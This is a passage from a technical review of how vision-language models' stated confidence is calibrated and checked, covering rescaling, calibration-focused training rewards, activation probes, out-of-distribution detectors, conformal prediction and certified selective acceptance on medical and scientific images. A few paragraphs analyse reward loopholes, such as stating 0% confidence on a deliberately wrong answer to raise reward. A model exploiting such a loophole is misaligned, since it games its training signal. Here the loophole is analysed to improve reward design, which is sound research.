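where k is a kind of image, P(k | c) is its share of the answers at confidence c, and a(k, c) is the accuracy on it. Suppose the model is right on 95% of the sharply focused cells that it rates at 0.9 and on 45% of the slightly blurred ones. On the old scanner, 90% of these cells are sharp, so the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. The new scanner has a shallower depth of focus and only 20% are sharp, so the accuracy is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 55%. The model treats every individual cell exactly as before.

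The formula also shows when a calibration map does transfer. If the model gave the blurred cells a confidence of 0.45 instead of 0.9, a new scanner would produce more answers at 0.45 and fewer at 0.9, but the accuracy at each level would stay the same. Overall accuracy would fall without affecting calibration. A map therefore transfers best when the model already assigns different confidence levels to the kinds of image whose proportions change with the new instrument.

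Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether temperature scaling transfers between real hospital datasets. They trained two conventional classifiers on CheXpert, a large X-ray collection, to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. They then fitted temperatures on 202 CheXpert images and applied those temperatures to another collection, MIMIC-CXR. The calibration error barely changed for any of the four combinations of classifier and condition. For fluid, one classifier's error stayed at 0.181.

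The better evidence that the correction failed is that the calibration error didn't improve, though the team puts more weight on the rise in the average confidence of wrong answers in all four cases. That rise would have occurred even if the correction had worked perfectly, because every fitted temperature was below 1, which raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. The failure was milder than in severe darkness, where a correction fitted on clean photographs made the error clearly worse.

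Their heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction suggest one way accuracy can change at a given confidence. One classifier concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident and correct detections of a collapsed lung, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The team suspects that collapsed lungs in the first collection often resulted from catheters inserted on the right side. If so, the classifier learned a cue that was reliable in one hospital and misleading in another, but there are too few cases to be sure.

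### Can a separate detector help?

If the confidence doesn't reveal that an image is unfamiliar, a second program might. An out-of-distribution detector compares each new image with a reference set, such as the images used to fit the calibration map. One standard method converts the image into a vector z with an encoder and computes its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d = minₖ √[(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)]

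Here μₖ is the average vector of class k in the reference set, and Σ describes how the vectors vary around those averages. A simpler method uses the distance to the most similar reference image. With either method, the researcher sets a distance limit that, say, 95% of familiar images fall within, and sends any image beyond it to a person.

Suppose a batch has 900 images from the old scanner and 100 from the new one, and the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It makes 90 mistakes on the first group and 45 on the second, so 13.5% of its answers are wrong. A detector that flags 90% of the new images and 5% of the old ones sends 135 images to a person. Of the 865 that remain, about 10.4% are wrong, so the stated 0.9 is nearly accurate again for those images. But 90 of the 135 mistakes remain, because most were on familiar images, and finding them still depends on the model's discrimination.

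Lehmann and colleagues consider detectors of unfamiliar images more promising than the model's own confidence, and describe two for satellite images. TARDIS uses a network's internal activations, and its developers tested it on 17 kinds of shift. SHRUG-FM combines signs of unfamiliar terrain, signs of unfamiliar representations and the prediction's uncertainty, and abstains when the risk is high. Neither team measured calibration, and Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether detection would improve it.

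A detector also measures difference, which isn't the same as difficulty. A new stain might change every colour on a slide without affecting the model's accuracy, and the detector would flag every image. Conversely, an X-ray from a second hospital might look ordinary even though a cue the model relies on means something different there. The choice of encoder matters too, because a detector may miss a change in the images if the encoder's representation barely responds to it. Lehmann and colleagues found the most stable representations mainly among the overconfident encoders. However, their measure of stability can stay high when all the vectors move together, and a distance-based detector could still detect such a move.

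Users of closed models can't see the model's activations. They can run a separate open encoder on the same images, but what is unfamiliar to that encoder may be familiar to the model that gives the answers.

An image file's metadata often records which scanner or telescope took the image, so no detector is needed to identify a change of instrument. The researcher still needs to know the model's accuracy on the new instrument, and a small labelled sample can provide a first estimate. Of 50 answers given with 0.9 confidence, about 45 should be right if the old calibration still holds, and about 27 if accuracy has fallen to 55%. Chance typically shifts these counts by only two to four, so 50 labels are enough to tell the two cases apart.

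## Can training or rescaling repair miscalibration?

A researcher can rescale a model's confidence using a small labelled sample of its answers. This takes seconds and leaves the model unchanged. If she has access to the model's weights and thousands of labelled questions, she can instead train the model to state its confidence more accurately, or train a second program to estimate it.

### Rescaling with one or two numbers

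Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the options, z₁ to z_K, by a single number T before converting them to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the scores for "dividing", "dying" and "resting" are 4, 2 and 1. With T = 1, the probability of "dividing" is 84%. With T = 2 it falls to 63%, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 98%. The researcher picks the T that gives the correct labels in her sample the highest probability overall.

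If the model reports only a single confidence c, T divides its log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), as in the earlier correction for food photographs. Platt scaling, c′ = σ(a · x + b), also adds an offset b, where x is either the confidence or its log-odds. Both methods use σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) to convert the result to a confidence.

Both methods are older than vision-language models. Byun and colleagues trace Platt scaling to 1999 and temperature scaling to 2017.

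The offset matters when a model is right less than half the time. MedGemma-27B wrote a confidence of 95 for nearly all of Sinhal and colleagues' tissue images, but was right on only about 40% of them. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94, and dividing by any positive T leaves them positive, so temperature scaling can't bring this confidence below 50%. The fitted temperature was 200, which turns 0.95 into 0.504. The ECE fell from 0.553 to 0.106, and most of the remaining error was the gap between 50% confidence and 40% accuracy. Platt scaling can close that gap. For example, with x = c, a = 4 and b = −4.2, 0.95 becomes 0.40.

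Neither method made MedGemma's confidence any better at identifying mistakes, because both keep the answers in the same order. For a right answer with confidence c⁺ and a wrong one with c⁻, a strictly increasing rescaling g gives g(c⁺) > g(c⁻) exactly when c⁺ > c⁻, and ties remain ties. Therefore

P(g(c⁺) > g(c⁻)) + ½ P(g(c⁺) = g(c⁻)) = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

and the AUROC stays the same. A Platt fit with a negative slope reverses the order, which helps only if the original confidence ranked answers backwards. Otherwise, better discrimination requires information that the original number doesn't contain.

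A fit can also fail on new images. This happened with X-rays from a second hospital in the test by Zhang and colleagues, and in severe darkness in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*.

### A reward that favours the true probability

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each training question, software scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To train for calibration, the score has to depend on the stated confidence. RLCR, a method first developed for text models, uses

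R = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign.

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c = p and negative otherwise, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, its average reward is 0.49 when it states 70%, 0.45 when it states 50%, and 0.40 when it states 100%.

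The reward also needs the y term. Without it, the best expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model could then get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With y, the best expected reward is p², which rises as the answer becomes more likely to be correct.

A reward for correctness alone, R = y, doesn't depend on the stated confidence c. Training still changes c, because each update affects the whole response, including the confidence at the end. If responses ending in "100" are right slightly more often than the rest, "100" becomes more common, and nothing in the reward stops this until the model states almost no other number.

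In *Separating Capability from Confidence* (September 2026), Xie, Hao and colleagues found this collapse in two small models they had trained on radiology questions with a reward for correct answers in the right format. On 1,061 test questions, the trained Qwen3-VL-2B stated a confidence of 1 for all but one answer, and MedGemma 1.5 4B did so for every answer. Averaged over three training runs, their accuracy was only 64% and 68%, respectively.

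The collapse may not always end at 100%. Over its three runs, MedGemma had an average ECE of 0.229, whereas stating 100% every time would have given about 0.32. Its AUROC was 0.506, so at least one of the other runs apparently settled on a lower but nearly constant number. That fits the explanation above, since a reward for correctness is the same whatever confidence the model states.

In this experiment, models trained with RLCR stated only confidences of 0 or 1, despite the Brier-type reward. The derivation assumes that the model can find the confidence with the highest expected reward, but reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model outputs during training. If the model outputs only 0 and 1, and its answer is correct with probability p, the expected squared error is p for 0 and 1 − p for 1. The better choice is then 1 whenever p is above one half, even though 0.7 might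 have scored higher than either.

### Separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

VL-Calibration, which Xiao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, adds a second confidence to this kind of training. The model describes the image, reasons, answers, and then rates its description and its reasoning separately from 0 to 10. After both ratings are divided by 10, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

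Φ = 2vr / (v + r)

where v is the visual confidence and r the reasoning confidence. If v is 0.3 and r is 0.9, Φ is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.60. A poor view of the image therefore lowers the overall confidence even if the reasoning seems sound.

The training data include the right answers but not labels for whether each description is right, so the method needs a substitute for v to match. It combines two measures described earlier, the shift D in the description's token probabilities when software hides 80% of the image, and the description's mean token entropy H:

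s = log(D + ε) − log(H + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The score is high if the description depends on the image and the model has little doubt about each token. The software then standardises s within each training batch and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, giving s̃. The full reward is

R = y − 2(Φ − y)² − 0.4(v − s̃)²

A further adjustment penalises the words of a description more heavily if the answer is wrong and those words had low visual certainty.

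Two features of this reward weaken its link to probability. Because s̃ is relative to the batch, it averages about 50% however good or bad the descriptions are, so v can at best rank descriptions. Doubling the calibration term also brings back part of the loophole described above. Without the visual term, the best expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. If the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, the model would get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so the models don't seem to have exploited this much.

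Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, diagrams and general reasoning. Qwen3-VL-4B's average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. Its accuracy also rose by 21 points, which by itself would lower an overconfident model's ECE. RLCR is a fairer comparison because it used the same problems and reached nearly the same accuracy. It had an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694.

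Splitting the confidence in two had almost no effect on its own, with an ECE of 0.164. Adding the visual score lowered the ECE to 0.121, and penalizing uncertain words more heavily lowered it to 0.098, so the benefit came from the extra training signal. However, Yang and colleagues found that the trained model's confidence responded less to its own description and reasoning.

Calibration depended heavily on how similar the test was to the training data. The 4B model's ECE was 0.026 on held-out problems from the training collection but 0.335 on the broader MMMU-Pro, hardly better than the best competing method's 0.340. Its AUROC was nearly the same on both, at 0.753 and 0.735. The model could still rank its answers to the less familiar questions by how likely they were to be correct, but its confidence was far too high. A new Platt fit could correct much of that overconfidence.

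### Blacking out the image and changing the options

In *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues trained medical models on four versions of each multiple-choice question. The image was either the original or entirely black, and the answer options were either the original ones or a shuffled set with wrong options taken from other questions of the same type. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers, *a*, became the target for its confidence.

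For each version, the training penalty includes

λ(c − a)² + (1 − λ)(c − ½)²

The first part is a Brier-type penalty. The second is an anchor, which the team added because confidence otherwise collapsed towards the extremes. Another part compares pairs of versions, j and k, that differ in only the image or only the options:

[(cⱼ − cₖ) − (aⱼ − aₖ)]²

If blacking out the image cuts accuracy from 90% to 40%, confidence should also fall by 50 percentage points. A final penalty keeps the wording of the reasoning and answer close to the original model's. Without it, MedGemma-4B's accuracy on one set of unfamiliar questions fell by 15 percentage points.

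The anchor moves the best number away from the true probability. Taken alone, the first two penalties are smallest at

c = λa + (1 − λ)/2

The team used λ = 0.2 for MedGemma, which on its own would limit the model's confidence to between 40% and 60%. The comparison between versions allows a wider range, but confidence still tends towards 50%.

Both models in the table learned from 4,000 OmniMedVQA questions. PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA were unfamiliar.

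| Test questions | Model | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | MedGemma-4B | 80.5% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 | 0.111 |
| OmniMedVQA | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.0% | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 | 0.143 |
| PMC-VQA | MedGemma-4B | 46.3% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.243 |
| PMC-VQA | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.0% | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 | 0.216 |
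| MedXpertQA | MedGemma-4B | 23.4% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.257 |
| MedXpertQA | Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.4% | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.278 |

Senoglu and colleagues report that their method reduces calibration error by 60% or more. Averaged over the three sets, the error fell by 63% for MedGemma and 70% for Qwen, but MedGemma's error rose on the questions most like its training data. It had become underconfident on those questions, with an average confidence of about 64%, roughly 16 points below its accuracy. The anchor would be expected to have this effect.

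The same shift towards middling confidence explains much of the improvement on unfamiliar questions. A model that states 50% confidence in every answer has a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy. On MedXpertQA, both trained models scored slightly worse than 0.25. On PMC-VQA, MedGemma scored barely better than 0.25 and Qwen clearly better.

Some of the gain in discrimination carried over to another dataset. Training MedGemma on PMC-VQA raised its AUROC by 0.107 on that dataset and by 0.100 on OmniMedVQA. However, training may not be the easiest way to improve discrimination. SteerConf, which needs no training and combines answers to prompts that ask for different degrees of caution, gave Qwen an AUROC of 0.692 on PMC-VQA, almost as high as the trained model's 0.703.

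### Reading confidence from a frozen model

Xie and colleagues kept the models they had trained for correctness but ignored the models' stated confidence scores. Their method, DualRead, freezes the model and feeds each finished answer back through it with the image and question. A small network uses the hidden activations just before the answer begins to estimate whether the model can solve the question. Two linear classifiers assess the answer itself. One uses the activations at the end of the answer, and the other compares the answer with the parts of the image whose activations most resemble it.

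This gives one score from before the answer and one from after it. Each goes through its own temperature scaling to give probabilities p₁ and p₂, which DualRead combines by averaging their log-odds:

c = σ(½ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + ½ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)))

For example, 90% before the answer and 60% after it combine to 79%.

The team trained the models and classifiers on 4,919 questions about 450 images from SLAKE, a radiology question set. They then tested them on other SLAKE images and on six collections not used in training, including pathology slides, figures from medical papers and chest X-rays. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, with the results for the six collections averaged. The team also retrained RLCR and VL-Calibration on SLAKE for comparison.

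| Source of confidence | SLAKE: accuracy | SLAKE: ECE | SLAKE: AUROC | Six others: accuracy | Six others: ECE | Six others: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.3% | 0.539 | 0.579 | 45.0% | 0.438 | 0.696 |
| Trained for correctness, stated | 63.9% | 0.359 | 0.535 | 49.4% | 0.472 | 0.507 |
| RLCR, stated | 60.8% | 0.150 | 0.822 | 49.2% | 0.363 | 0.613 |
| VL-Calibration, stated | 59.1% | 0.183 | 0.756 | 49.7% | 0.306 | 0.633 |
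| Simpler classifier on activations | 63.9% | 0.042 | 0.942 | 49.4% | 0.209 | 0.697 |
| DualRead | 63.9% | 0.031 | 0.952 | 49.4% | 0.217 | 0.666 |

DualRead's results on SLAKE are excellent. They also show that the activations of the model trained for correctness still contained information about its errors after its stated confidence had become useless. But a simpler classifier that reads the activations at a single point did nearly as well on SLAKE and slightly better on the other datasets.

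On unfamiliar images, every version trained on SLAKE had a worse ECE than on SLAKE, and none had a higher AUROC than the original model's 0.696. The comparison slightly favours the original model, because the team computed its confidence from token probabilities rather than from a single written number. Even so, a laboratory with images unlike SLAKE would have gained little discrimination from any of this training. The results for MedGemma were a little better. DualRead's AUROC on the six collections was 0.647, compared with 0.590 for the original MedGemma.

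Even the remaining discrimination came partly from the mix of questions. On VQA-RAD, another radiology set, DualRead with Qwen had an AUROC of 0.73 overall, but only 0.641 within yes-or-no and similar closed questions and 0.554 within open ones. Qwen answered 64% of the closed questions correctly but only 16% of the open ones, so much of the overall AUROC reflects the difference between the two kinds of question.

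When the images changed, AUROC fell less for repeated sampling than for DualRead. From SLAKE to VQA-RAD, the AUROC of agreement among eight sampled answers fell from 0.831 to 0.765 for Qwen and from 0.740 to 0.739 for MedGemma. DualRead's fell from 0.952 to 0.728 for Qwen and from 0.947 to 0.756 for MedGemma. Sampling may have lost less because agreement depends much less on a particular set of marked answers, and the mix of questions probably helps it as well. However, sampling requires eight full answers, while DualRead needs only one extra pass.

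The team also replaced images with real ones that had a different correct answer. When the swap made one of Qwen's right answers wrong, DualRead's confidence was higher for the original image 78% of the time on SLAKE, counting ties as half. That figure fell to 62% on the six unfamiliar collections, so the link between confidence and image also weakened.

### A probability for every land-cover option

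For questions with a fixed set of answers, a model's confidence can be computed from its raw scores for each option, so the model doesn't have to write it. *EarthJev* (Benfenati, Rinaldi and Tommasino, 2026) adapts a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions about Sentinel-2 satellite images, such as which type of land covers most of a scene, using all 12 spectral bands in the data. The prompt lists the options under letters, and the program converts the model's scores for those letters into probabilities. Because it generates no text, it is 6.8 times faster than the same model trained to write its answers.

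The training penalty adds the Brier score to cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right option. For a yes-or-no question, the expected cross-entropy is

−p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

This is also smallest when c = p, so ordinary training on labelled answers already favours the true probability, unlike a reward for correctness alone.

After training on 70,890 questions, EarthJev answered 86.0% of 36,028 test questions correctly with an ECE of 0.006, before any temperature scaling. Its good calibration probably comes from training on tens of thousands of questions very similar to the test. Avoiding text generation does not explain it, because four models that Benfenati and colleagues trained to write their answers to the same questions had an ECE of 0.005 or 0.006 when the team read out the probabilities of those answers.

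The labels also made calibration easier. They came from a European land-cover map, and the team left out questions whose answers were close to a boundary, such as those comparing two classes with nearly equal areas. The map omits features smaller than 25 hectares, while each scene covers 144 hectares. A calibrated probability here is the chance that an answer matches the map, which can differ from what is on the ground.

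For questions with several options, users also need to read EarthJev's top probability, rather than its "confidence", as the estimated chance of being right. "Confidence" is 0 when all options are equally likely, and with four options, a top probability of 70% gives a "confidence" of 60%.

EarthJev did much worse on questions that other authors wrote about images from the same collection. On a set that included counts, seasons and relative positions, it correctly answered 60% of the yes-or-no questions and 40% of the four-option questions. If its average confidence on the yes-or-no questions had stayed near 86%, it would have been overconfident by 26 percentage points. Benfenati and colleagues trained it on images of ten European countries from 2017 and 2018 and did not test its calibration in other regions or seasons, so the 0.006 does not show how well calibrated it would be on a scene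 from the Amazon.

### Which gains survive new images?

Only part of the discrimination gained in training carries over to unfamiliar data. In the medical tests, AUROCs above 0.88 on familiar questions fell to between 0.49 and 0.70 on unfamiliar collections. VL-Calibration's ranking held up better when tested on MMMU-Pro instead of its training problems, but the method did much worse when Xie and colleagues retrained it on SLAKE, which has far fewer images and a narrower range of questions. Broad training data may matter more than the choice of method, though no experiment has varied the two separately.

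Training that reduces calibration error on one collection of images may not reduce it on another. Training that makes a model more cautious helps on any new collection where the model does badly, but can make it underconfident where it does well. The improvement therefore depends on the model's accuracy on the new images, which researchers don't know until they have labelled some of them.

None of these tests isolates the effect of changing the instrument, because the new collections differ in their subjects and questions as well as their images. A cleaner test would ask a trained model the same questions about the same specimens imaged on two scanners.

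Until someone runs such a study, a laboratory with a new instrument should compare methods by their AUROC on labelled images from that instrument, then fit Platt scaling on the same labels. The comparison should include the original model and repeated sampling, which sometimes did as well as the trained alternatives. For a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, repeated sampling and rescaling are the simplest options to try first.

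## When can a researcher accept an answer without checking it?

Researchers can accept all answers above a confidence threshold without checking each one if they have shown that errors are rare among those answers, and send the rest to a person. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces this approach, called selective prediction, to work by Chow in 1957. It doesn't show that any particular answer is right, even one with 95% confidence. The confidence scores only have to rank the answers well, but researchers need labelled images to measure how common errors are above the threshold.

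### Three hundred answers without an error

Suppose a researcher fixes a confidence threshold and runs the model on new images from her microscope. An expert then checks 300 random answers above the threshold and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. She can therefore say, with 95% confidence in the usual statistical sense, that the error rate for answers above the threshold is below about 1%. More generally, n random answers without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, at the same confidence level.

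If the expert finds k errors among n answers, the limit is the error rate p that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

At that rate, k or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time.

| Errors among 300 accepted answers | Observed error rate | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The expert needs to check only the accepted answers. If the threshold accepts the model's answers for 40% of images, the model must process about 750 images to produce 300 answers for the expert to check.

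This calculation assumes that she chose the threshold beforehand. If she tries 100 thresholds on the same labels and keeps the best, its result is probably due partly to luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Look Again Before You Abstain*. With 100 thresholds, 300 answers without an error support a limit of only 2.5%, and a limit of 1% requires 757. It takes fewer labelled images to choose the threshold on one set and test that single threshold on another.

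Sometimes no confidence threshold makes a model's answers reliable enough to accept unchecked. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tested o3 and Gemini 3 Pro on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of questions about high-resolution images that include diagrams, tables and satellite scenes. It measured coverage, the share of answers that could be accepted with at most 5% of them wrong. Prompting the models to state their confidence, without any special training, gave zero coverage for both, because even the top-rated answers contained too many errors. In the paper's method, the model also returns the part of the image it relied on, and a small trained model scores whether that crop shows the right place and supports the answer. This raised coverage to 1.7% for o3 and 12.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The method needs no access to a closed model's internals, but a person would still have to check most answers.

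### Conformal prediction returns a shortlist

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs a fixed list of options and a number for each. In the earlier example of one cell, the model gave "dividing" 70%, "dying" 20% and "resting" 10%. The steps are:

1. Collect n labelled cells that played no part in training, say 99.
2. Score how badly the right label fits each cell, using s = 1 − p(right label). If the right label got 70%, the score is 0.30.
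3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cells and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new cell, keep every label that scores at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%. The example cell gets the set {dividing, dying}. A cell with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3% would get only its top label.

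The guarantee is

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where y is the right label for image x and C(x) is the set. It follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new cell comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, since a bad model simply produces larger sets.

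The 10% miss rate depends on the new cell resembling the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. With images from a blurrier microscope, the model tends to give the right labels lower probabilities, so their scores fall in the top places more than 10% of the time and the sets miss the right label too often.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained conventional classifiers on tumour slides from three clinics. The conformal prediction sets met their coverage target on other images from those clinics, but missed it on slides from two new clinics and when the team changed the proportions of the labels. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

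The guarantee also holds only on average. On a collection of skin images, the sets met their target overall, but they included the right label more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for every other class, including melanoma.

The conformal guarantee doesn't cover single-label sets taken on their own. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two cases that both satisfy a 90% target with two classes. In the first, 80% of the sets contain only the correct label, 10% contain only the wrong label and 10% contain both, so one single-label answer in nine is wrong. In the second, 90% of the sets contain both labels and 10% contain only the wrong one, so every single-label answer is wrong. A researcher who wants to accept answers unchecked should therefore use a tested threshold. Conformal sets are more useful as a shortlist for a person, and then only if there are more than two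 options, since a set containing both "dividing" and "not dividing" doesn't narrow the choice for a pathologist.

### Eighteen models on science questions

In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to 18 vision-language models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They used half of each set for calibration and half for testing, with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives accuracy and average prediction set size for five of the models, using the score described above.

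| Model | ScienceQA (school science) | AI2D (science diagrams) | WorldMedQA-V (clinical images) | MMMU-Pro (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 90.4% / 1.0 | 81.8% / 1.3 | 49.9% / 3.5 | 30.6% / 6.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.4% / 1.3 | 71.6% / 1.8 | 63.1% / 2.8 | 34.0% / 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 79.0% / 1.6 | 73.7% / 1.8 | 63.8% / 3.8 | 25.6% / 7.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5% / 1.8 | 68.2% / 2.2 | 58.2% / 3.1 | 26.0% / 8.0 |
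| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.1% / 2.5 | 48.8% / 3.0 | 28.2% / 4.7 | 11.2% / 9.2 |

On school science questions, the best sets contain about one answer. On clinical images, where questions have up to six options, they contain about three or more. On MMMU-Pro, they rule out only one to three options in ten. Most sets include the right answer close to 90% of the time, as intended.

Azad and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at estimating their own uncertainty. Set size is weak evidence for this, because more accurate models tend to have smaller sets anyway. It also can't reveal overconfidence, because if the same increasing function raises every probability, the cut-off moves too and the sets stay the same. The conclusion therefore doesn't contradict Byun and colleagues, who measured calibration directly on radiology questions and found that larger models weren't consistently better calibrated.

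The team also calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. They call the result stable because the average rate of including the right answer fell only from 93.5% to 92.8%. But answer sets calibrated on MMMU-Pro included the right answer on clinical images only 83% of the time. Where the rate held up, it had often started above the target. Answer sets calibrated on ScienceQA, for example, included the right answer 99% of the time even on ScienceQA.

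When a model didn't return token probabilities, the team asked it how likely each option was. Those results are unreliable. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 are identical on all six sets of questions, including an accuracy of 73% on each, so the tables probably contain an error.

### How many answers can a hospital accept?

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how many answers a hospital could accept for a given number of labels. The counting method turned out to matter, and the June version of the paper, titled *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, used a different one.

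Researchers tested five open models: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-14B, Gemma-3-27B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and DeepSeek-VL2. The models averaged 61% accuracy on questions from SLAKE (radiology), 47% on GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image) and 40% on PATH-VQA (pathology).

The current version compares nine ways of estimating confidence. Two use token probabilities. Three use prompts: P(True), a self-rating from 0 to 100, and an average over ten paraphrases of the question. The other four are classifiers that use the models' activations, and the team first trained them on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. One of these classifiers, BICR, learns partly from the difference between the real image and a blank one.

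For each method, the team tried 100 thresholds and kept the lowest one whose error rate they could bound within a set tolerance, after correcting for testing multiple thresholds. Certified coverage is the share of test answers above that threshold. The main tolerance was 20%, so up to one in five accepted answers could be wrong.

A hospital can use all its labels to set the threshold, or it can use half to retrain the classifier on its own questions and the other half to set the threshold. The table compares these two options at the largest number of labels, with one threshold for all five models.

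| Questions | Labels | BICR, threshold only | Token entropy, threshold only | BICR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,000 | 6.8% | 11.3% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | 0% | 0% | 11.4% |

On PATH-VQA, the team could not certify any coverage when it used labels only to set a threshold, no matter how many it used. After retraining with 2,500 labels, a person still had to check almost 89% of the answers. At a tolerance of 10%, neither approach certified any coverage for the five models together.

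Researchers rarely need a single threshold for five models of very different quality, and a hospital with one good model can certify a much larger share of its answers. On SLAKE, the best method without retraining certified 48% to 55% of answers from each of the three most accurate models. Retraining can reduce certified coverage when labels are scarce. With 500 labels, one model's certified coverage was 48.7% with the threshold alone and 5.1% after retraining, because retraining left only half the labels to test the threshold.

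The usual scores, AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), didn't predict these results. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and token entropy had almost the same AUROC, at 0.627 and 0.625, but with all the available calibration labels, BICR certified 2.1% of the answers and token entropy certified 7.1%. On SLAKE, the method with the lowest ECE certified fewer answers than token entropy did. The share certified depends on how few errors there are among the most confident answers, while AUROC and ECE average over all answers.

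The study also shows why the bound is necessary. When the team picked the lowest threshold without the bound, requiring only an observed error rate of at most 20%, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With the bound, this happened in 1 of 210 cases. A fixed cut-off of 0.8, which needs no labels, accepted answers in 28 cases. The error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of those and was as high as 72%.

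### Fifty cells from one slide

The June version treated the five models' answers to the same question as independent and certified 24.5% of SLAKE answers for BICR. But several models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so five answers to one question provide less information than answers to five different questions. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted each question once, certified coverage fell to 6.0%.

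Even this may be an overestimate, because SLAKE has about 12 questions per image and only 180 images. Counting by image is appropriate if the hospital will use the model on new scans, and it reduced the 6.0% to zero and the retrained classifier's 37.6% to 30.6%. A biologist has the same problem with 300 cells from six slides. If one slide is badly stained, the model may misread all 50 of its cells, so the limit of 1% no longer holds.

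The team also trained a classifier that received only the text of each question. It ranked answers better than the original BICR on all three sets of questions, evidently by learning which kinds of question the models usually get right. However, it certified less than half as many answers as the retrained BICR on SLAKE, and none on the other two sets. The retrained BICR had therefore learned more than the type of question, but it may not have learned whether the model had used the image. On GMAI-MMBench, some answers stayed the same when the team swapped in an unrelated photograph, and none of the trained classifiers gave those answers lower confidence than the rest.

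The accepted answers may also be the ones that save the least work. On SLAKE, the questions the team rated most consequential made up 15% of all questions, but only 5% of those whose answers BICR would accept at the 20% tolerance. No clinician checked these ratings.

### Testing a model on a laboratory's own images

Suppose a laboratory tolerates an error rate of 5% among accepted answers, and an expert needs one minute to label an image. The following procedure takes about 15 hours of expert labelling, plus roughly two hours a month.

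1. Label 300 images, drawn at random from those the model will read and from as many specimens as possible. Two experts working independently need ten hours in total. This shows whether the model is as accurate on these images as on public benchmarks, and how often the experts themselves disagree.

2. Run the controls. Repeat the 300 questions without the images, with wrong images, and with images degraded in three steps. This takes 1,500 extra requests and some time to confirm that each wrong image changes the correct answer. It catches confidence that comes from the wording of the question, and it shows where to set limits on brightness and sharpness.

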